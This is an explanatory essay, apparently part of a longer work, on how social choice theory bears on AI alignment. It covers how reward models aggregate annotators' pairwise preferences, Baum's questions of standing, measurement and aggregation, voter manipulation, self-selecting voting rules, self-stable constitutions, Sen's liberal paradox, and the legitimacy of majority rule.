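Developers often simplify the data first by replacing the responses for each pair with the majority's choice. This changes how the system settles disagreements, although it looks like removing noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that the rule becomes the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by the number of head-to-head majority contests they win. In the example, B then wins two contests, C wins one and A wins none, so C moves ahead of A.

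### Near-duplicate answers

The Borda count's result can change with the options on the ballot, which is a bigger problem for language models than for elections. A model can word the same answer in many ways, and how many of those wordings end up in the comparisons is largely accidental. Suppose 100 people rank three answers as follows.

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | X | Y | Z |
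| 15 | X | Z | Y |
| 35 | Y | X | Z |
| 25 | Z | Y | X |

Y beats both X and Z by 60 to 40. A reworded version of Z is then added. Everyone ranks it next to the original, and half prefer the new wording.

| Answer | Average win rate before | Average win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| X | 57.5% | 63.3% |
| Y | 60% | 60% |
| Z | 32.5% | 38.3% |

X now has the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind and 60 of the 100 people still prefer Y. X gains because it beats Z by a larger margin than Y does, and the rewording makes that margin count twice.

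One remedy, proposed by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. If Z and its rewording share the weight that Z had alone, Y comes first again. But someone has to decide how to measure closeness. A measure based on wording could treat two medical answers as duplicates when they differ in a single word but recommend opposite treatments.

Another approach drops the scores. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains a language model to do as well as possible in comparisons with any rival model, which in the ideal case leads to the maximal lottery. In the example, the maximal lottery would choose Y with or without the rewording, because Y is the Condorcet winner. When there is a cycle, adding an exact copy of an answer does not change the other answers' probabilities, but Halpern and colleagues warn that adding a nearly identical answer can.

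### Reversing a unanimous preference

The Borda count never ranks an option above another that everybody prefers, but a reward model in use can. It has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it works from their features and can't set each answer's score independently. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the score is the answer's length multiplied by a number *w*. Ten people rank a short answer of 100 words, a medium one of 200 and a long one of 1,000.

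| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Medium | Short | Long |
| 1 | Medium | Long | Short |
| 2 | Long | Medium | Short |

All ten prefer the medium answer to the short one, which favors a positive *w*. But each comparison affects the fit in proportion to the difference in length. The medium answer is only 100 words longer than the short one, while the long answer is 800 words longer than the medium one and 900 longer than the short one. Most people rank the long answer below each of the others, so these comparisons outweigh the unanimous one. The best fit lowers the score by about 0.11 for every 100 words, so it ranks the short answer above the medium one.

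More features would help here, but they do not remove the problem in general. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2024 proof that it can arise for any score that is a weighted sum of features, under a wide range of fitting methods. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) cite a later proof for more complicated formulas. They also show that if the features of three answers place them on a line, a weighted score can produce only two of the six possible rankings, the order along the line and its reverse.

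Nasipuri and colleagues propose a different way to fit the weights. Their method adds a separate correction to each answer's score so that the corrected scores agree with every unanimous preference, and with every majority preference except those it must drop to break cycles. It looks for weights whose scores need small corrections and contradict few of these preferences. It then discards the corrections, because they don't help score new answers.

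They tested the method on rankings from the Habermas Machine experiments, in which people in groups of five each ranked four statements. They used 500 groups in each trial and represented each statement as 768 numbers.

| | Bradley–Terry fit | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous preferences reversed | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Other majority preferences reversed | 22.7% | 1.7% |

The Bradley–Terry figures show that the problem occurs with real preferences, though reversals of unanimous ones are uncommon. The improvement is large, but the researchers measured it on the same rankings they used to fit the weights. With 768 weights for 2,000 statements, a method can match those rankings closely and still do badly on new statements, which a reward model has to score.

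### The score and the system trained on it

A fitted reward model has no goals of its own and gives the same answer the same score every time. The language model that developers train against it is a separate system and may not share the score's good properties.

In the standard method, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's score and β controls how strongly training follows it, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a language model originally gives A, B and C with equal probability, and B's score is 0.45 higher than the other two scores. If β is 1, B's probability rises from 33 to 44 per cent. If β is 10, it rises to 98 per cent. But if the original model gave B only 1 per cent of the time, a β of 1 raises that to 1.6 per cent. The annotators' preferences and the scores are the same in all three cases.

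The same scores can produce two different voting rules. If training follows the scores as strongly as possible, the language model always gives the Borda winner. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that instead chooses between two answers with the probabilities that the fit predicts. If people's preferences depend on weighted features and the questions in use are like those in training, each person gains as much on average as if the system picked a random annotator for each question and followed her choice. Developers choose between these rules when they set the strength of training, although this may look like a technical setting.

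Training can also lead the language model to answers that no annotator compared. The length-based score was fitted to answers of 100 to 1,000 words, but it gives its highest score to an empty answer. A language model trained on that score would learn to write as little as possible, although all ten people preferred 200 words to 100. A vote count can't fail this way because it can only choose an option from the ballot.

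The participants in Pittsburgh saw one another's models, discussed the Borda count and helped set the weights of the votes. The annotators, by contrast, may never find out how their disagreements were settled, because fitting a single score to pooled comparisons hides how it resolves conflicts, as Halpern and colleagues observe. An annotator whose view lost therefore can't judge whether the rule treated her fairly, and may not know that there was a vote.

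## Who chooses the voters, the options and the rule

A fixed rule gives a result for every combination of ballots, but it doesn't determine whose ballots to collect, which options to list on them or why a group should use that rule rather than another. For example, before annotators can compare a language model's answers, someone has to recruit them, write their instructions and pick the answers.

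### Standing, measurement and aggregation

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) sorts these decisions into three kinds: *standing* (whose views count), *measurement* (how to find out what those views are) and *aggregation* (how to combine them). He is writing about AI systems meant to follow society's values. One of his examples is a self-driving car that can either go faster, which suits its passengers, or save energy, which is better for almost everyone else.

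Suppose a town of nine people has to set the speed of its self-driving taxis. In a questionnaire, three of the five people who use the taxis ask for the fast setting, while the other two and the four non-users ask for the slow one. If everyone counts equally, slow wins six to three, but each of Baum's three decisions could reverse the result.

- *Standing*: if only users count, fast wins by three to two.
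- *Measurement*: three of the people who asked for slow taxis drive their own cars fast, as do the three who asked for fast taxis. If the town goes by how people drive, fast wins by six to three. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast and thinks people should slow down, and either her driving or her answer could pass for her true view.
- *Aggregation*: suppose the town counts messages instead of people. If the three who want fast taxis send ten messages each and the other six send two each, fast wins by 30 to 12. Baum thinks something similar happened to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned obscenities from a vocal minority of users.

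Measurement can matter just as much with real data as in invented examples. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses. The annual rates ran from −6 per cent, at which the future counts for more than the present, to infinity, at which the future counts for nothing. Much of the variation seems to come from how researchers measured the rates.

Baum argues that designers can't leave these decisions to the process itself. A group can vote on who should have a vote, but someone must first decide who takes part in that vote. In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Children, future generations and animals need someone else to speak for them, and someone has to choose that person.

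Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, similarly argue that combining people's views "merely relocates" the moral choices. This is a strong objection to designers who hope to avoid ethics altogether, but a weaker one to those who only want to limit their own influence. If they count all nine people and follow the result, they have made a moral choice about who gets a say but let the town decide how fast the taxis go.

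### Choosing the options

Whoever lists the options can also change the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a group choosing where to have dinner. A Chinese restaurant beats an Indian one by 52 per cent to 48. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are then listed separately, its supporters split evenly between them, and the Indian restaurant wins under plurality. Instant runoff would prevent this by eliminating one floor and transferring its votes to the other, but no rule can elect a restaurant that nobody listed.

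Annotators see only a few of the answers a language model could give. Conitzer and colleagues mention letting annotators write the answer they prefer, which gives them some control over the options.

People may also want a say in whether a system should exist. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) list decisions that developers make before there are any answers to compare, such as what data to use, what the system should aim for and whether to build it. They suggest that the people affected agree in advance on standards the finished system must meet. For a program that filters job applications, each person could name the most bias they would accept, and the group could adopt the median, which gives nobody a reason to exaggerate.

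Some groups may deserve more weight in some of these decisions. Bachmann and colleagues think people should set the weights democratically too, perhaps through a council advised by experts. They leave open who counts as affected, so someone would still have to decide who may sit on the council.

### Changing the voters

Baum's later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), examines ways to change the result by interfering with the inputs. A designer can give standing only to allies, ask loaded questions or draw voting districts to suit one side. People outside the design process can change who the voters are. If the three people who want fast taxis forced four of their opponents to leave town, they would win three to two, even though the rule still counted every resident equally.

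The worst way to change who votes is to kill opponents. Baum imagines one country that builds a powerful AI to follow the values of everyone alive, and another that has spent its money on weapons. The second country could take control of the AI by killing everyone in the first. Past violence has a similar effect. A rule that counts only the living gives less weight to the values of Indigenous peoples because so many of them were killed. If AI systems had votes, their owners could outvote everyone else by copying the software.

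Baum calls all of these manipulation, but his definition also covers teaching ethics and campaigning for women's suffrage. A group therefore needs a standard for telling good manipulation from bad. Baum argues that this standard can't come from society's aggregated values, because manipulation changes those values. In the taxi example, people voting after the expulsions might well approve of them.

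He suggests three places to look for a standard.

- *Existing law*: this works where a fair process has already banned killing or fraud, but it is no help under a dictatorship.
- *A better account of standing, measurement or aggregation*: this supports women's suffrage, but a rule that counts only living adults has no objection to killing them.
- *An ethical theory that does not depend on anyone's votes*: this can condemn the killing directly, but people disagree about which theory is right.

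Baum is right that a group can't derive its whole standard from its own votes. This circularity would matter less if every plausible choice of voters and rule gave the same answer, but in the taxi example it might not. In a vote beforehand, the whole town would probably have rejected the expulsions by six to three, while the users alone might have approved them by three to two. The town therefore needs an argument other than a vote for giving non-users a say.

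### Rules that choose themselves

A group might hope to avoid outside judgments by using a rule to choose the rule. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2006) gives an example with 19 voters.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | C | B | D |
| 4 | B | A | C | D |
| 5 | C | A | B | D |
| 6 | D | B | A | C |

The same ballots can make A the winner under the Borda count, B under a rule that elects whichever option beats every other head to head, C under a two-round runoff and D under plurality. If the voters then rank the four rules by the winners they produce, each rule elects itself, because the new ballots are the old ones with each option's name replaced by the name of the rule that elects it.

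Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, set a harder test: a rule must choose itself whatever people's rankings are and whatever other rules are on the list. He showed that only dictatorships pass among rules that always pick one winner, treat options alike and elect any option that everyone ranks first.

The Borda count can fail to select itself when people use it to choose a voting rule. Suppose two people rank five options A, B, C, D, E and a third ranks them E, B, C, D, A. Under the Borda count, B wins with nine points to A's eight. The three then use the Borda count to choose between keeping it and adopting a dictatorship, a rule that copies the first person's ballot and would elect A. The first two people prefer A to B, so they vote for the dictatorship. With only two choices, the Borda count is the same as majority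 rule, so the dictatorship wins.

Koray's test is hard to pass because, for any subset of the options, the list may contain a rule that elects each one. Choosing between those rules is like choosing between the options they elect, so a rule that passes must keep its winner when losing options drop out. A Condorcet method does this whenever there is a Condorcet winner. It doesn't in a cycle of three options, because whichever option it picks loses to one of the others when the third drops out.

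Elections for public office nearly always have a Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet method used to choose among voting rules would nearly always choose itself, if ties between rules with the same winner were broken in its favor. This is a weak recommendation, because a dictatorship always chooses itself.

Koray and Slinko made the test easier by banning rules that ever elect an option everyone ranks below another. With at least three voters, only one more kind of rule then passes. It discards any option that everyone ranks below another, then elects the remaining option that a particular person likes least. They also point to work by Nicolas Houy, who assumed that people care about the rules themselves. Someone might reject a dictatorship even if it would give her what she wants. If the first two voters in the Borda example felt that way, the Borda count would survive.

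### Rules that a group would keep

People usually choose a constitution before they know which decisions it will apply to. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) treat a constitution as a pair of rules, one for ordinary decisions and one for changing the first. A constitution is *self-stable* if the group, voting under the second rule, would not change the first.

Suppose a five-member club will vote on many proposals for change. Three members are reformers, who each support a proposal with probability 2/3. The fourth is a moderate, who supports it with probability 1/2, and the fifth is cautious and supports it with probability 1/3, all independently. Each member cares only about how often they get the result they want, which depends on how many votes a proposal needs to pass.

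| Votes needed | Each reformer | Moderate | Cautious member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | 51.2% | 34.6% |
| 2 | 72.2% | 58.0% | 42.6% |
| 3 | 71.6% | 68.5% | 60.5% |
| 4 | 55.6% | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| 5 | 38.3% | 54.9% | 71.6% |

If the club uses the same threshold for changing its rules, no threshold is self-stable. At a threshold of three, the three reformers lower it to two, and the other two members can then raise it back to three. At four, everyone except the cautious member prefers three. At five, everyone prefers four, and at one, everyone prefers two.

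The club can stop this by requiring three votes for ordinary business and four for changing the threshold. The three reformers are then one vote short, and only the cautious member wants a higher threshold. The published version, *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), proves that every society has a self-stable constitution, but that in many societies no constitution using the same rule for both purposes is self-stable. It calls constitutions with a single rule "dangerously simplistic".

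A self-stable constitution can still be bad. If the club had started by requiring four votes for ordinary business and five for changing the threshold, the cautious member could have blocked any change forever, even though the other four would all prefer a threshold of three.

### Agreeing before interests are known

Buchanan and Tullock thought people could agree unanimously on a constitution if they didn't know whose interests it would favour. A constitution applies to many future decisions, so no one can easily tell which rule will suit them best.

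Suppose the club members don't yet know what their views will be, and each thinks she is equally likely to end up in any of the five positions. She can then expect to get her way 68.8 per cent of the time with a threshold of three, 63.5 per cent with two and 61.6 per cent with four. Thresholds of one and five are worse than any of these. All five members would therefore choose three, and they could also agree to require four votes to change it. This gives each member a reason to accept the result of a later vote even when she loses.

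Buchanan and Tullock thought that different decisions called for different voting thresholds. A higher threshold protects people from decisions that harm them, but makes agreement slower and harder. A group might accept a simple majority for repairing roads but want near-unanimity for taking people's property.

In practice, people often know a lot about their future interests. A religious minority can predict which votes it will lose, and the cautious member may already know that she is cautious. If she does, she has a reason to hold out for a threshold of four, and a unanimity requirement lets her do so. Another problem is who gets a say in choosing the rule. Men agreed on many old constitutions without the consent of the women, slaves and later generations who would live under them.

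### Matters to keep out of the vote

People may also want to leave some decisions to individuals. Sen's example of Lewd, Prude and *Lady Chatterley's Lover* shows why this can be difficult. Both men prefer Prude reading the book to Lewd reading it. If society respects both this shared preference and each man's right to decide about his own reading, its ranking of the options forms a cycle.

Sen's theorem generalises this by showing that no rule can at once accept all rankings, respect unanimous preferences, give at least two people the final say over one private matter each, and always avoid cycles.

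The men agree only because each wants to control what the other reads. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a group should ignore preferences about what other people get, since counting them gives some people influence over others' lives as well as their own. If the rule ignores them here, it counts only Lewd's wish to read the book and Prude's wish not to. Lewd then reads it, and there is no cycle. Sen later suggested that one person voluntarily respecting the other's rights can be enough to avoid the cycle. Prude, for example, could ask the group not to count his wish to keep the book from Lewd.

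Gibbard proposed letting people waive their rights. Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd didn't. Both would prefer this to Lewd reading it, but someone might have to watch Prude to make sure he read it.

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to putting private choices into a social ranking. On his view, people first exercise their rights, and the group then chooses only among the options that remain. A non-agentic system can easily respect this limit, because nobody has to give it ballots about what Lewd reads.

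Deciding what counts as private is much harder. The temperature inside a taxi concerns its passengers, but the taxi's speed also affects people on the street. Ignoring all preferences about other people's lives would also exclude good ones, such as wanting a neighbour's child to have enough to eat. Voting on where to draw the line would again require deciding who may vote.

Sometimes people don't need a joint decision. Conitzer and colleagues point out that diners who disagree can go to different restaurants, and that different groups might have their own AI systems. They warn that this could divide people unnecessarily and that the systems might come into conflict. Separate systems also would not work for choosing a taxi's speed, because it affects everyone on the street.

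### Why the losers should accept the result

Even when a vote is the right way to decide a matter, the losers may ask why the result should bind them. One answer is that the rule treated everyone equally, as majority rule does in May's theorem. But Bachmann and colleagues note that an AI system can treat everyone's preferences equally by ignoring them all.

The philosopher David Estlund makes a similar objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008). Tossing a coin also treats people equally. If equality were the only reason to hold a vote, the town could set the speed of its taxis by tossing a coin instead.

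A coin does not respond to what people want, and May's conditions exclude it for that reason. But responsiveness is a separate requirement from equality, and even the two together are not enough to justify majority rule. If the town drew one of its nine questionnaires at random, everyone would have the same influence and more support would improve an option's chances, but the fast setting would win one time in three, against the wishes of six people.

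Estlund thinks voting also has to produce better decisions than chance would. He argues that a democratic procedure has authority partly because it tends to decide well, and because people with any reasonable point of view can accept that it does. Someone who loses can therefore think the majority made a mistake and still have a reason to comply. Estlund does not conclude that experts should rule, because knowing more does not by itself give anyone a right to command, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

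Estlund's account needs a standard for good decisions that is independent of the vote. Baum makes the same point about AI. If we hope an AI will have better values because it learns them from many people, "better" can't just mean whatever those people want. For his standard, Estlund appeals to disasters that nearly everyone would recognise, such as war and famine. Such disasters are a good reason to prefer an elected parliament to a lottery, but they have little bearing on whether a vacant lot should become a park or a garage. In decisions like that, the simpler advantage of majority rule over a coin flip is that more people get what they want.

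In *Social Choice and Legitimacy* (2014), the political scientists John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn take Arrow's theorem to show that groups often have conflicting aims and no ranking that satisfies all of them. They argue that legitimacy depends on giving reasons, so a legitimate government has to explain how it traded off these aims. They also argue that a group can always find a choice it can explain in this way, though it can't explain every choice.

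Roughly, an explanation in their theory is a series of options in which each improves on all the earlier ones by the group's own standard, and every option left out is worse than something in the series. Suppose the council choosing between a park, a garage and a school uses majority preference as its standard. It can defend the park with the series garage, park, because the park beats the garage and the omitted school loses to the garage. It could defend the garage or the school in the same way. It could not defend the same park at twice the cost. The costlier park beats only the garage, so its series could contain only those two options, and neither beats the cheaper park.

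This does not fully answer the two councillors who prefer the school to the park. They can say that the school would have beaten the park head to head, and the council can reply only that the garage would have beaten the school. A program could find the options that can be defended in this way, but here there are three. The council would have to choose one for some further reason, or draw lots and explain why it thought that fair.
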